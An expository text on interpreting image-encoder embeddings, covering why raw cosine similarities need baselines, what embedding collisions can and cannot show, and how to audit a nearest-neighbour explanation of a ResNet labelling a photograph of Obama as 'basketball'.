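These correlations compare groups of trials, which hides the variation between single trials. Crowded pictures are more likely to contain a close rival, but they are also harder to search, so crowding may explain part of the effect. Distances between embeddings still seem to matter for ordinary errors. It is unclear whether these errors differ from people's, since people who see several objects briefly can also attach one object's colour to another's shape.

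### Why a high cosine means little without a baseline

The embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, because both start with 10. If every embedding in the collection starts with a number close to 10, that number does little to tell inputs apart. Subtracting the collection's average, here (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

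Real encoders can behave rather like this. *UISearch* (Ayli, Jalloul and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cosine for every pair among about 20,000 screenshots of financial software. The last column shows how many standard deviations a cosine of 0.96 is above or below the mean for all pairs.

| Encoder | Average cosine | Standard deviation | Position of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-base | 0.94 | 0.041 | 0.5 above |
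| CLIP-ViT-Base | 0.96 | 0.032 | average |
| DINOv2-large | 0.89 | 0.067 | 1.0 above |

In the second CLIP model, an average pair of screenshots would meet the CLIP half of the criterion for CLIP-blind pairs, although Tong and colleagues set that threshold for a different version of CLIP and for photographs. How strong a similarity a cosine of 0.96 indicates therefore depends on the encoder and the collection of images.

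Ayli and colleagues also call this narrow range "representation collapse" and argue that the differences between cosines of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 are noise, so the encoders cannot rank the screens. The averages don't show this. An encoder always gives the same image the same embedding, and a ranking uses only the order of the cosines, so small differences could still put the right screen first. The researchers' own method produced a much wider spread (average 0.18, standard deviation 0.11), but so would random embeddings, which would be useless for search. The screens also came from a single company's software and may well look alike to people. The measurements are a good reason to distrust a fixed threshold, but they don't establish that CLIP fails to distinguish screens that people find different.

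Every query has a nearest neighbour, even if nothing in the collection resembles it. In a collection of 20,000, that neighbour will be much closer to the query than the average pair of items are to each other. Its distance should therefore be compared with the distances between other queries and their nearest neighbours.

### What one collision can refute

A single collision shows that inputs with close embeddings don't always look alike to people. Most ordinary inputs with close embeddings may still look alike, which may be all a search engine needs. To test whether they do, researchers would have to take the matches a system returns in normal use and ask people how many are wrong.

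A collision also doesn't reveal which features a network relies on. If a photograph of a dog and a patch of static have the same representation, the network has dropped whatever distinguishes them, but the activations they share could stand for fur, ears or something people have no word for.

To identify the features a model uses, researchers have to change its representation of an input and see how its output changes. Savietto and colleagues took the part of an image's representation that pointed in the direction for the object's actual colour, say red, replaced it with an equal amount of blue, and asked the model what colour the object was. With directions calculated by averaging embeddings, the three models gave the new colour in 85 to 96 per cent of trials on real photographs. Directions taken from classifiers trained to detect the colours worked in only 3.7 per cent of trials in two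 of the models. A direction can evidently help tell inputs apart without being the one the model uses.

### Auditing one analogy

Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to examine a single mistake. A widely used ResNet had given the label "basketball" to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. Stock and Cissé had published this example in a study of such models' biases. The ten training images nearest to the photograph in the last hidden layer showed basketball players, seven of them black and three white, often with the ball in the air. The network may have chosen "basketball" because the photograph resembles these pictures, but the neighbours alone don't establish that.

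The ten nearest images came only from the class the network had predicted, so they would have been basketball pictures even if hundreds of images from other classes lay closer. An auditor would need to repeat the search over the whole training set.

The auditor should then compare these distances with baselines. Suppose the closest basketball picture has a cosine of 0.90 with the photograph. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so if one random pair in 100,000 reaches 0.90, a typical photograph has about 13 training images at least that close, and the match is unremarkable. The auditor should also measure the distance to randomly chosen basketball pictures. If these are almost as close as the ten closest, the ten probably share little with the photograph that other basketball pictures don't, and the auditor shouldn't draw strong conclusions from the players' clothes or skin colour.

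The auditor can then use the same cosine as the tolerance in a search for collisions. The auditor alters both noise and unrelated pictures, looking for images that show something else but are at least as close to the photograph as its supposed analogue is. These searches will almost certainly succeed in a standard network, so success alone reveals nothing particular about this case. The auditor can learn more by comparing the size of the change with the size needed for other photographs, and by looking for equally close, unaltered photographs that have nothing to do with sport.

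To test which resemblance mattered, Papernot and McDaniel cropped the football out of the photograph. The label changed to "racket", and the new neighbours, again from the predicted class, were all white tennis players. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that the ball contributed to the original label, without ruling out an effect of skin colour. But cropping also changes the framing, and the tennis players shared a green background and white clothes with the photograph. Useful controls would be a crop that removed as much of the picture but kept the ball, and versions that changed only the clothes or only the skin colour.

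A second network can show whether the match is peculiar to the first. Ranks are a better basis for comparison than raw cosines, since each encoder has its own baseline. If the basketball pictures drop from the top ten to the middle of the list, the analogy depends on one network's invariances. If they stay near the top, the analogy gains only mild support, because networks can share a geometry that people lack. The three models that Savietto and colleagues tested arranged colours almost identically, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between them.

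Comparing the inputs at earlier layers shows where the match begins. A match that appears only in later layers may reflect a desirable invariance, so the labels of the photograph's early-layer neighbours are a more useful check. In Papernot and McDaniel's tests, the early-layer neighbours of adversarial examples had a wider mixture of labels than those of ordinary images. If the labels of the photograph's early neighbours are also unusually mixed, the final match deserves less trust.

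People should judge the analogy without knowing the network's output, since it is easy to find a resemblance between two pictures once told there is one. Each participant could see the photograph alongside one of the ten neighbours and a random basketball picture, and say which of the two is more like the photograph. If participants choose the neighbour only about half the time, the analogy adds nothing to the label "basketball". If they choose it reliably, the auditor can ask them what it has in common with the photograph, then remove that feature from the photograph to see whether the network's neighbours change.
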